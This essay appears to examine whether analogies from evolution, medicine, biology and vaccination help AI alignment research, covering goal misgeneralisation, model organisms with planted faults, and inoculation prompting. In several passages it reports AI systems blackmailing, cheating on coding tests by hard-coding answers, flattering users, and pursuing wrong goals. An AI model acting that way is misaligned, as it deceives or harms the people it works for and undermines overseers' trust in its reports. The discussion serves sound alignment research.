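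(Dan Hendrycks makes a separate claim that isn't an analogy at all. He argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance, an argument that the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine. It depends on which systems people copy and keep, and could be true even if training were nothing like evolution.)

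An analogy can assume its conclusion if its source is badly chosen. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and still maul its owner as an adult. Matthew Barnett asked why she hadn't picked a golden retriever. People raise all of these animals by hand, so the conclusion depends on what the listener already knows about how the chosen animal turns out.

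Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee can illustrate a possibility. Showing that the danger is likely would require explaining why chimpanzees attack and retrievers seldom do, and which of those reasons apply to AI. One reason is that people bred retrievers to be gentle, so the argument again depends on how well developers can select. Barnett would rather replace such analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. A critic replied that Barnett's own forecast, a "straightforward extrapolation" of present trends, also assumes that the future will resemble something familiar. It does, but it at least starts from AI systems that people can examine.

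### Agents that went the wrong way

If the comparison with evolution is a good guide to neural networks, it should have predicted something about them. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some candidate predictions. Species lose organs they no longer use, much as networks trained on a new task often lose their skill at an old one. Most organisms can be poisoned, and most networks have inputs that fool them. These parallels are real, but researchers already knew these facts about networks.

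One exchange shows how easy it is to fit the comparison to a result that is already known. An item on the list is that training has a best learning rate (the size of each adjustment), just as evolution has a best mutation rate. A critic noted that the best learning rate usually falls during training. Nobody had used evolution to predict this, but a defender then observed that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, and argued that somebody clever could have made the prediction.

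The critic thought the brain was a better source because it had inspired designs, including networks for recognising images. He knew of no advance in the field that had come from evolution.

Experiments on *goal misgeneralisation* come closer to a test. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations and compared them with humans' pursuit of food and love instead of descendants. In the best-known example, an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun kept running to where the coin had always been in training after the coin was moved, even though the coin was the only source of reward.

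In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned no reward.

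Some of this had been predicted before Langosco and colleagues ran their experiments. Barnett proposed the game with keys and chests in 2019, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger suggested a maze experiment in 2020. The idea of goal misgeneralisation therefore does well on the second of the four questions. The comparison with evolution deserves less credit, because the prediction can be made without it. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue.

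Agents went for the coin far more often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another method also got an agent to pursue the coin, by letting it continue learning on the changed levels without any information about reward there.

Shah, Varma and colleagues found the same pattern in other systems (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with two unknowns that it had to ask the user about. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" because it had learned to ask a question before answering.

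These were small agents and a language model that is weak by 2026 standards. Evidence from later models is harder to interpret. Barnett and colleagues discuss six lines of evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for "alien drives", including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour. The labels "human" and "alien" don't help much here, because either could describe a drive to win approval.

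*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns a different goal even if the reward is correct. If raters liked flattery, the flattering chatbot did what its training rewarded, so its case belongs with Goodhart's law. The same may be true of cheating on code, if the cheats passed the tests. Mythos 5's attack on outsiders in July 2026 is a stronger candidate for misgeneralisation, because the model worked capably at something that it mostly described as harmful when asked. But classifying the attack would require knowing whether training had rewarded that kind of persistence.

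### Is this distribution shift under another name?

Machine learning researchers already used the term "distribution shift" for cases where a model is given inputs unlike its training data. They also knew that models can rely on misleading cues. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a photo of a cow on a beach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance, and an earlier version of their paper used the name "objective robustness failure". A sceptic could say that goal misgeneralisation is just error on new inputs, described as if the system wanted something.

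A system that merely breaks should do about as badly as one acting at random, while a system that pursues the wrong goal well can do much worse. Shah and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained with a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and lost points at sphere after sphere, even though it could see its score. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

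The usual remedies may also make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a wrong goal can do more harm if it gets better at predicting the results of its actions. Suppose an agent heads for a place worth −10, reaches it with probability p, and otherwise scores 0. Its average score is −10p, so if better navigation raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the average falls from −5 to −9. Someone who expected only "error on new inputs" would have predicted that better navigation would raise the score.

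If the skills are intact, a little extra training should also correct the behaviour much faster than training from scratch would. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model could quickly be tuned to do the intended task.

The weak point is deciding when a system has a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ that an agent takes:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

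The first number adds up how likely the path is for an agent pursuing each possible goal R, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand, η(R). The second does the same for "devices", which are fixed rules d that don't aim at anything. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward is low and the first number is larger than the second on average.

The verdict depends on how plausible we consider each possible goal. The agent that got stuck was near the top of the map, so it would count as highly successful if "stay near the top" were a plausible enough goal. Shah and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a "non-trivial" task, but deciding what is non-trivial takes judgement. That is easy for CoinRun, because an agent that gets past new obstacles on every level is clearly good at reaching the end, but it will be harder for a chatbot that gives one odd answer.

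So the term is more than a new name, at least for agents that act over many steps. We can use it to predict which way they will fail and to see that greater skill can make the failure worse. It adds nothing when the failure is a single wrong label on a picture of a cow.

### Counting possible goals

None of these experiments shows that an AI is nearly certain to end up with a wrong goal. People often support that claim with a counting argument: a great many goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, few of them match what its developers intended, so it will probably have one of the others. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way when they say that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of them turn out badly once the AI is powerful.

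Barnett et al. reply that the same could be said of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. There are many possible reasons for sharing cookies, and most of them may not be generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are probably poisoned. The reply is effective against an argument that only counts possibilities, but less effective when applied to AI, because we have long experience with coworkers and share their biology.

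In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the more technical objection that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always overfit, which they don't. Suppose inputs consist of ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and a network learns the right yes-or-no answers for half of them. There are 2⁵¹² ways to fill in the other 512 answers, and exactly one is entirely right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get about half of the new answers right, and its chance of reaching even 60% would be about three in a million. Real networks often do far better, so training must favour some ways of filling in the answers over others.

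Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training searches over settings of a network's parameters, and far more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one. The count should therefore give simple rules more weight, and it then correctly predicts that networks generalise. If each extra bit in a rule's description halves its weight, a 20-bit rule outweighs a 30-bit one by about a thousand to one.

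This makes counting goals workable in principle, but the answer now depends on numbers that nobody has. Say the intended goal takes 20 bits to describe and a thousand unintended goals fit the training equally well. If each of those takes 25 bits, together they outweigh the intended goal by about 31 to 1. If each takes 35 bits, the intended goal outweighs them by about 33 to 1. So neither a preference for simplicity nor the number of unintended goals is enough to show whether good behaviour is likely. That depends on how simple "do what people really want" is, compared with something like "say what raters approve of", for a network that has already read most of what people have written.

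The experiments bear on one version of the argument, the book's suggestion that an AI's preferences may be so chaotic that training it twice would give different results. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training from different random starting points, and their agents behaved consistently each time. The agents had learned the same wrong goal, which a person could have guessed by noticing where the coin always was.

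## Can an analogy be useful if it predicts nothing?

People who compare AI training with evolution could defend the comparison without claiming that it predicted anything, by saying that it gave researchers an idea for experiments worth running. Scientists often borrow a way of working from another field, rather than a claim about their own. But it is harder to judge whether what they borrowed was useful than whether a prediction came true.

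### Borrowing a strategy

Hesse described two purposes for comparing a source with a target. One is prediction, and the other is persuasion, as when somebody compares a state to a father to convince citizens that they owe it obedience. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) add a third purpose, which is to find strategies to try. They call this kind of comparison a generative analogy. If two problems are alike, a strategy that solved one may be worth trying on the other.

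Their example of a success is the genetic code. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, a long chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Cells make proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and nobody knew how the bases determine which amino acid goes where. The physicist George Gamow proposed treating this as a code-breaking problem, in which the task was to find the rule that translates a text in a four-letter alphabet into one in a twenty-letter alphabet. Scientists then borrowed methods from cryptanalysis and tested candidate codes on the best computers of the day.

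The strategy worked, though somewhat indirectly. A four-letter alphabet has only 16 two-letter words, too few for twenty amino acids, but 64 three-letter words. A code with words of equal length therefore needs at least three letters per word, and the real code uses three. But Gamow's code had overlapping words, and in 1957 Sydney Brenner showed that known proteins contain more combinations of neighbouring amino acids than an overlapping three-letter code allows. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first word by chemistry. They gave a cell extract an artificial message that repeated one letter, and got a protein that repeated one amino acid. The idea of a code had both suggested what kind of answer to look for and led to predictions, some right and some wrong.

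Ratti and Zuchowski's example of a failed generative analogy is Lord Kelvin's theory, from the 1860s, that atoms are vortices, like smoke rings in an invisible fluid that fills space. They think it failed because atoms have parts, which nobody can usefully study with methods made for vortices. They add that philosophers of science still discuss the theory because some of its supporters were famous. Scientists usually abandon an unsuccessful strategy without writing it up, so failed generative analogies leave few records.

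It is hard to tell how often analogies lead to strategies that work if failures are less likely to be recorded than successes. Suppose scientists try 100 borrowed strategies and ten of them work. If historians hear of every success but only one failure in ten, they will count ten successes and nine failures, and put the success rate at about 53% when it is really 10%.

### Testing AI systems like drugs

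Ratti and Zuchowski's main example comes from the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has long coped with the problems people find troubling in machine learning. Doctors know that certain drugs help but have little theory of why, and they often don't know what the molecule does in the body. Machine learning systems likewise find associations in data, rely on little theory and are opaque. Medicine manages the risk with clinical trials, so perhaps machine learning can too.

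The details come from clinical translation, London and Jonathan Kimmelman's term for the process of finding out how to use a substance as a treatment. A series of trials shows that a drug works, and also at what dose, for which patients and for what purpose. Ratti and Zuchowski propose collecting similar information about an AI system: the conditions in which developers built and tested it, how they measured its performance, and what it is for.

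They give examples of failures that such information might have prevented. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had picked up on differences in how hospitals positioned patients. Another system rated people with asthma as unlikely to die of pneumonia. The rating was accurate only because hospitals treated those patients intensively. Using it to decide whom to treat first would have been dangerous, because that decision depends on the risk before treatment.

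Ratti and Zuchowski deny that this analogy is predictive, for two reasons. First, it compares two processes rather than two objects, and it carries over a way of testing them. Second, the three shared features don't entail that trials will work. People know from experience that trials work in medicine, but they can only assume that something similar is likely to work for AI.

The first reason describes well what the analogy transfers. The second sets too strict a standard. No argument from analogy entails its conclusion, so even Franklin's note about lightning would not count as a prediction. "Something similar is likely to work" is itself a prediction about a strategy, and it would be wrong if hospitals that received all this information chose no better systems than hospitals that received only an accuracy score.

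Without the medical vocabulary, the proposal is to record where an AI system's data came from, how well the system works for different groups, and what it is for. Much of this did come from medicine, since Ratti and Zuchowski draw on reporting guidelines that extend older ones for clinical trials, though an engineer might have thought of it without the analogy. A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, whereas developers can retrain an AI system every month, so Ratti and Zuchowski include retraining in what developers should report. Their examples illustrate the proposal but don't test it, because they are all failures that people had already discovered.

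### Carnot's falling heat

A comparison can be productive even when its picture of the target is wrong. The French engineer Sadi Carnot wanted to know how much work an engine can get from heat, and in 1824 he compared heat to falling water. The work from a waterwheel depends on how much water falls and how far. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that falls from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, and he assumed that all of it arrives at the bottom. His argument then works for either kind of machine:

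1. An ideal waterwheel is reversible. The work it gets from a falling litre is just enough to lift a litre back up.
2. If another wheel got more work from the same fall, it could drive the ideal wheel backwards, return all the water to the top and have work left over. That would be perpetual motion.
3. So no wheel can beat a reversible one. For the same reason, no engine working between two given temperatures can beat a reversible engine, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

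Heat isn't a conserved fluid, because an engine turns some of it into work. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and Kelvin kept Carnot's conclusion but gave it a new premise, that heat never flows from cold to hot by itself. If an engine takes in heat Q at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at T₂, the most work it can do is

$$W = \frac{Q}{T_1}\,(T_1 - T_2)$$

This still looks like a waterfall, with a quantity multiplied by a drop, but the quantity is Q/T₁ instead of heat. Clausius later called it entropy. An ideal engine that takes in 1,000 joules at 500 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin carries 2 units of entropy down a drop of 200 kelvin, so it does 400 joules of work. The other 600 joules leave as waste heat, which carries all the entropy to the bottom, where Carnot thought all the heat arrived.

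Carnot's comparison of heat to falling water gives little support to loose analogies, though people sometimes cite it in their defense. It had a definite consequence, that the working substance makes no difference to the limit on an engine's efficiency. His reasoning was also explicit enough for later physicists to find the false premise and replace it.

### Specimens trained to misbehave

Alignment researchers have borrowed a strategy from biologists, who study mice and fruit flies to learn about animals that are harder to experiment on. Instead of waiting for a fault to appear by itself, researchers deliberately train an AI model to have one, such as flattering its users or misbehaving when it sees a secret phrase. They call this model a *model organism* of misalignment. For instance, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports using small datasets to produce several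 controlled failures, including sycophancy, which is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *Scheming AIs* (2023) credits the strategy to Evan Hubinger and colleagues and describes it as starting with artificial cases and gradually making them more realistic, with less "spoon-feeding".

It is less clear what such a specimen can teach us about a system that went wrong by accident. The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie have argued that common descent justifies inferences from model organisms in biology. A mouse's cells work much like ours because mice and humans share an ancestor. AI researchers can rely on a similar relationship when they make a specimen from the same base model as the system they care about, and that relationship can be far closer than the one between mice and humans. But the shared origin doesn't extend to the fault, which someone introduced deliberately.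 Biologists have this problem too. Many drugs worked in mice engineered to have something like Alzheimer's disease, then failed in patients.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, describes a puzzle he calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mouse is a good guide to a human disease, we seem to need to know already how the disease works in humans, in which case we wouldn't need the mouse. His solution is to compare the two species only at the stages where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Feeding it to people to see which animal they resemble would be unethical, so scientists studied how human liver tissue processes it. They found that the tissue lacks the very efficient defence that protects mice, which made rats the better guide.

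Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked for differences of this kind in AI specimens in *How to train your model organism*. They retested 80 small models in which other researchers had planted a hidden rule for a decision, such as whether to buy a car. Compared with the base model, these specimens scored 85.7% on general conversation and only 46.7% on how natural their written reasoning looked. Both scores improved substantially when Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by direct preference optimisation. None of the eleven earlier projects they compared fully reported whether its specimens could still hold an ordinary conversation.

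The damage matters because researchers use specimens to test which tools can detect a hidden fault. One such tool, the logit lens, translates a model's internal state into the words the model is closest to producing. Across 19 specimens from another project, it revealed the planted quirk better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so someone who tried it only on damaged specimens would have underrated it. This is decent evidence that how researchers make a specimen affects what they conclude from it, though the models were tiny by current standards, with one or two billion parameters.

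Wang and colleagues recommend making specimens that stay as close as possible to the base model apart from the fault. That removes one relevant difference, but planted faults still differ from accidental ones. A system that acquires a bad goal during months of reinforcement learning may be very unlike its base model, and the bad goal may be hard to separate from its skills. A specimen can show that a fault is possible and that a tool can sometimes find it, but it provides almost no evidence about how common the fault is.

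Following Steel's advice, researchers could compare planted and accidental faults directly. They could rank several detection tools by how well they find planted faults, then rank the same tools on faults that developers discovered by accident, such as Mythos 5's willingness to attack outsiders. Agreement between the rankings would be a reason to trust results from specimens, but if the rankings differed, improving scores on specimens could waste effort.

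### Asking for the fault during training

The other borrowing is *inoculation prompting*, which two groups published in October 2025. Developers use it when training examples are useful but also show a trait they don't want the model to learn. They leave the examples unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the trait. When they remove the instruction after training, the model shows the trait much less than if it had been trained without the instruction.

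The simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, a model trained on these answers picks up both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary letters.

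Tan and colleagues also used the method against *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect in three datasets, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art and music.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a test. With two of the four instructions to cheat that they tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It had apparently learned from the examples to write code and follow instructions without learning to cheat by default.

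*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The vaccine and the mechanism

The name suggests a vaccine, which exposes the body to a harmless form of a germ so that it can resist the real one. Psychologists had already borrowed this idea. According to *When Truth Misleads* (2026), William McGuire proposed in 1964 that people who see a weakened version of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, will resist the full version later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis that found this works in many settings, and even against arguments the treatment didn't mention.

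| | Vaccination | Inoculation against persuasion | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure | a weakened germ, or part of one | a weakened argument and its refutation | full-strength examples and a request for the trait |
| What develops | an immune response | counterarguments | a link between the request and the trait |
| Later exposure | resistance | resistance | ? |

Wichers and colleagues were already testing the idea when they learned that Tan's group was doing the same, and Tan then suggested the name. So in their case, at least, the vaccine analogy supplied a name for the method but didn't even help them come up with it.

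The proposed mechanism is that training changes a model more when the model gave the example a low probability. If a model shows a trait with probability p, the usual training loss is −ln p, and the push on the model's log-odds of showing the trait is 1 − p. If p is normally 0.01, the first example pushes with a strength of 0.99. If an instruction has already raised p to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Wichers and colleagues say the instruction removes the pressure to make the trait part of the model's normal behaviour.

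The vaccine analogy and the mechanism imply that different instructions should work. Somebody reasoning from vaccines might try a mild request, since the first dose has to be weak. According to the mechanism, the best instruction is the one that makes the untrained model show the trait most strongly, and developers can measure this before training.

Wichers and colleagues tested how well an instruction's ability to elicit a behaviour before training predicted its success afterwards. The correlations were 0.90 for a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit, and 0.57 for both sycophancy about maths and cheating on code by Mixtral. The method failed for Qwen 2, where none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat but some still worked very well.

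These results favour the mechanism over the vaccine analogy, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The calculations also included irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English", so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between instructions that mention the trait and ones that don't. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked against sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

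Tan and colleagues first taught a model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then used those sentences as the inoculation instructions. Neither sentence mentions a trait, so any effect had to come from how the model had learned to respond to it. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct request for capitals. The mechanism explains why both sentences worked, but not why they differed in strength.

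A rival explanation is that a model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed text present during training. If so, even an irrelevant sentence should help once developers remove it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven set-ups and concluded that this explains part of the effect in at least some of them. It can't be the whole explanation, since Tan's group found that an instruction much like a successful one, but that didn't mention the flaw, did nothing against emergent misalignment.

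The best support for the mechanism comes from cases where inoculation prompting should fail. If no instruction can get the untrained model to show a trait, no instruction can make the training examples less surprising. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three such cases: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Riché and colleagues then replaced the instruction with an *adapter*, a removable set of extra parameters trained to produce the trait. They attached it during training and discarded it afterwards, and this worked in all three cases. Making the vaccine analogy more accurate would not have suggested the adapter.

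However, an instruction can reduce a bad behaviour without producing the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports tests of 16 instructions on maths questions where the user gives a wrong answer. When the instruction came after the user's message, agreement with the user fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points. But in every condition, the models genuinely corrected the user less than 0.6% of the time. They mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or kept the user's mistake while seeming to disagree. How strongly an instruction elicited sycophancy beforehand only weakly predicted its effect, so the earlier correlation of 0.57 may not be reliable.

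### What happens on later exposure?

The question mark in the table stands for how an inoculated model responds when asked for the trait again. The vaccine analogy suggests it should resist, but the mechanism gives no reason to expect that, because training never discouraged the trait when it was requested.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers that included 90 matching the biography of Adolf Hitler. When they asked the model for its name in the format of those answers, it said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then tried inoculation, training ten more copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With it, the models on which inoculation had worked nearly always gave the name. Even the opposite instruction, "Never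 adopt any unexpected characters", often led them to give it.

A reminder of the first exposure can make an inoculated model far worse than an untreated one, the reverse of what a vaccine does. This doesn't always happen. In Wichers's experiments, inoculation increased compliance with requests for the bad behaviour in only two of six models, and the model trained on Reddit became less rude when asked to be rude. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation instruction produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had been trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's.

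*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that the trait returns most strongly when a new prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training. Similarity in internal state predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording did, though only for two behaviours in one model family.

Africa and Holmes used the mechanism to design a repair. If training ties the trait to the instruction, developers can use an instruction that nobody can type. They invented a new token, a unit of text with no spelling, taught the model what it meant, used it as the instruction during training and deleted it before release. After training with an ordinary English instruction, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed that instruction. After training with the new token, it gave them 0.1% of the time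 when a user typed the same English. The repair failed on sycophancy and harassment. An attacker with access to the model's parameters could still bring the trait back in two of the three models tested. In one, the trait returned nearly as strongly as after inoculation in ordinary English, and in the other about half as strongly. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait without deleting it. A developer who took the word "inoculation" literally might not check whether the trait was still there.

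### Is "fruitful" too easy a standard?

Ratti and Zuchowski count a generative analogy as successful if it produces a fruitful research strategy. A critic can object that almost any strategy produces something if enough people work on it, so if results of any kind count, it's hard to see how an analogy could fail. Kelvin's vortex analogy was useless for chemistry, but it led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to start cataloguing knots, because Tait thought that different elements might be vortices knotted in different ways. Mathematicians developed his catalogue into a theory that they still use.

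The objection is right about the standard as it stands, but it doesn't follow that only predictions about the target should count. Researchers can also test whether a strategy does better than the alternatives. They would need to say beforehand what problem the strategy should help with, and compare it with what competent people would do without the analogy.

Inoculation prompting would be easy to test. Researchers could choose a trait that nobody has tried to inoculate against, write forty instructions asking for it, and publish three rankings of their expected effectiveness before training. One ranking, based on the mechanism, would start with the instruction that elicits the trait most strongly. Another, based on the vaccine analogy, would start with the mildest request. The third would come from engineers who had heard of neither and guessed. If the mechanism's ranking matched the results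 no better than the engineers' guesses, the mechanism would have little practical value for choosing instructions, even if it correctly explained why some of them work.

A health service could test the idea, drawn from medicine, that AI needs something like clinical trials. It could give some hospitals all the information that Ratti and Zuchowski recommend about several AI systems, and give others only the usual performance scores. Each hospital would then choose a system, and the health service would count serious errors over the following year.

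The missing failures are harder to deal with, but funding agencies have a partial record of them, because researchers write grant proposals before they know how the work will turn out. A historian could take every proposal from a given year that borrows its strategy from another field, match each with a proposal on the same problem that doesn't, and check which had solved their problems ten years later. The sample would include failures whether or not they had famous supporters, so the historian could estimate a success rate without that bias.
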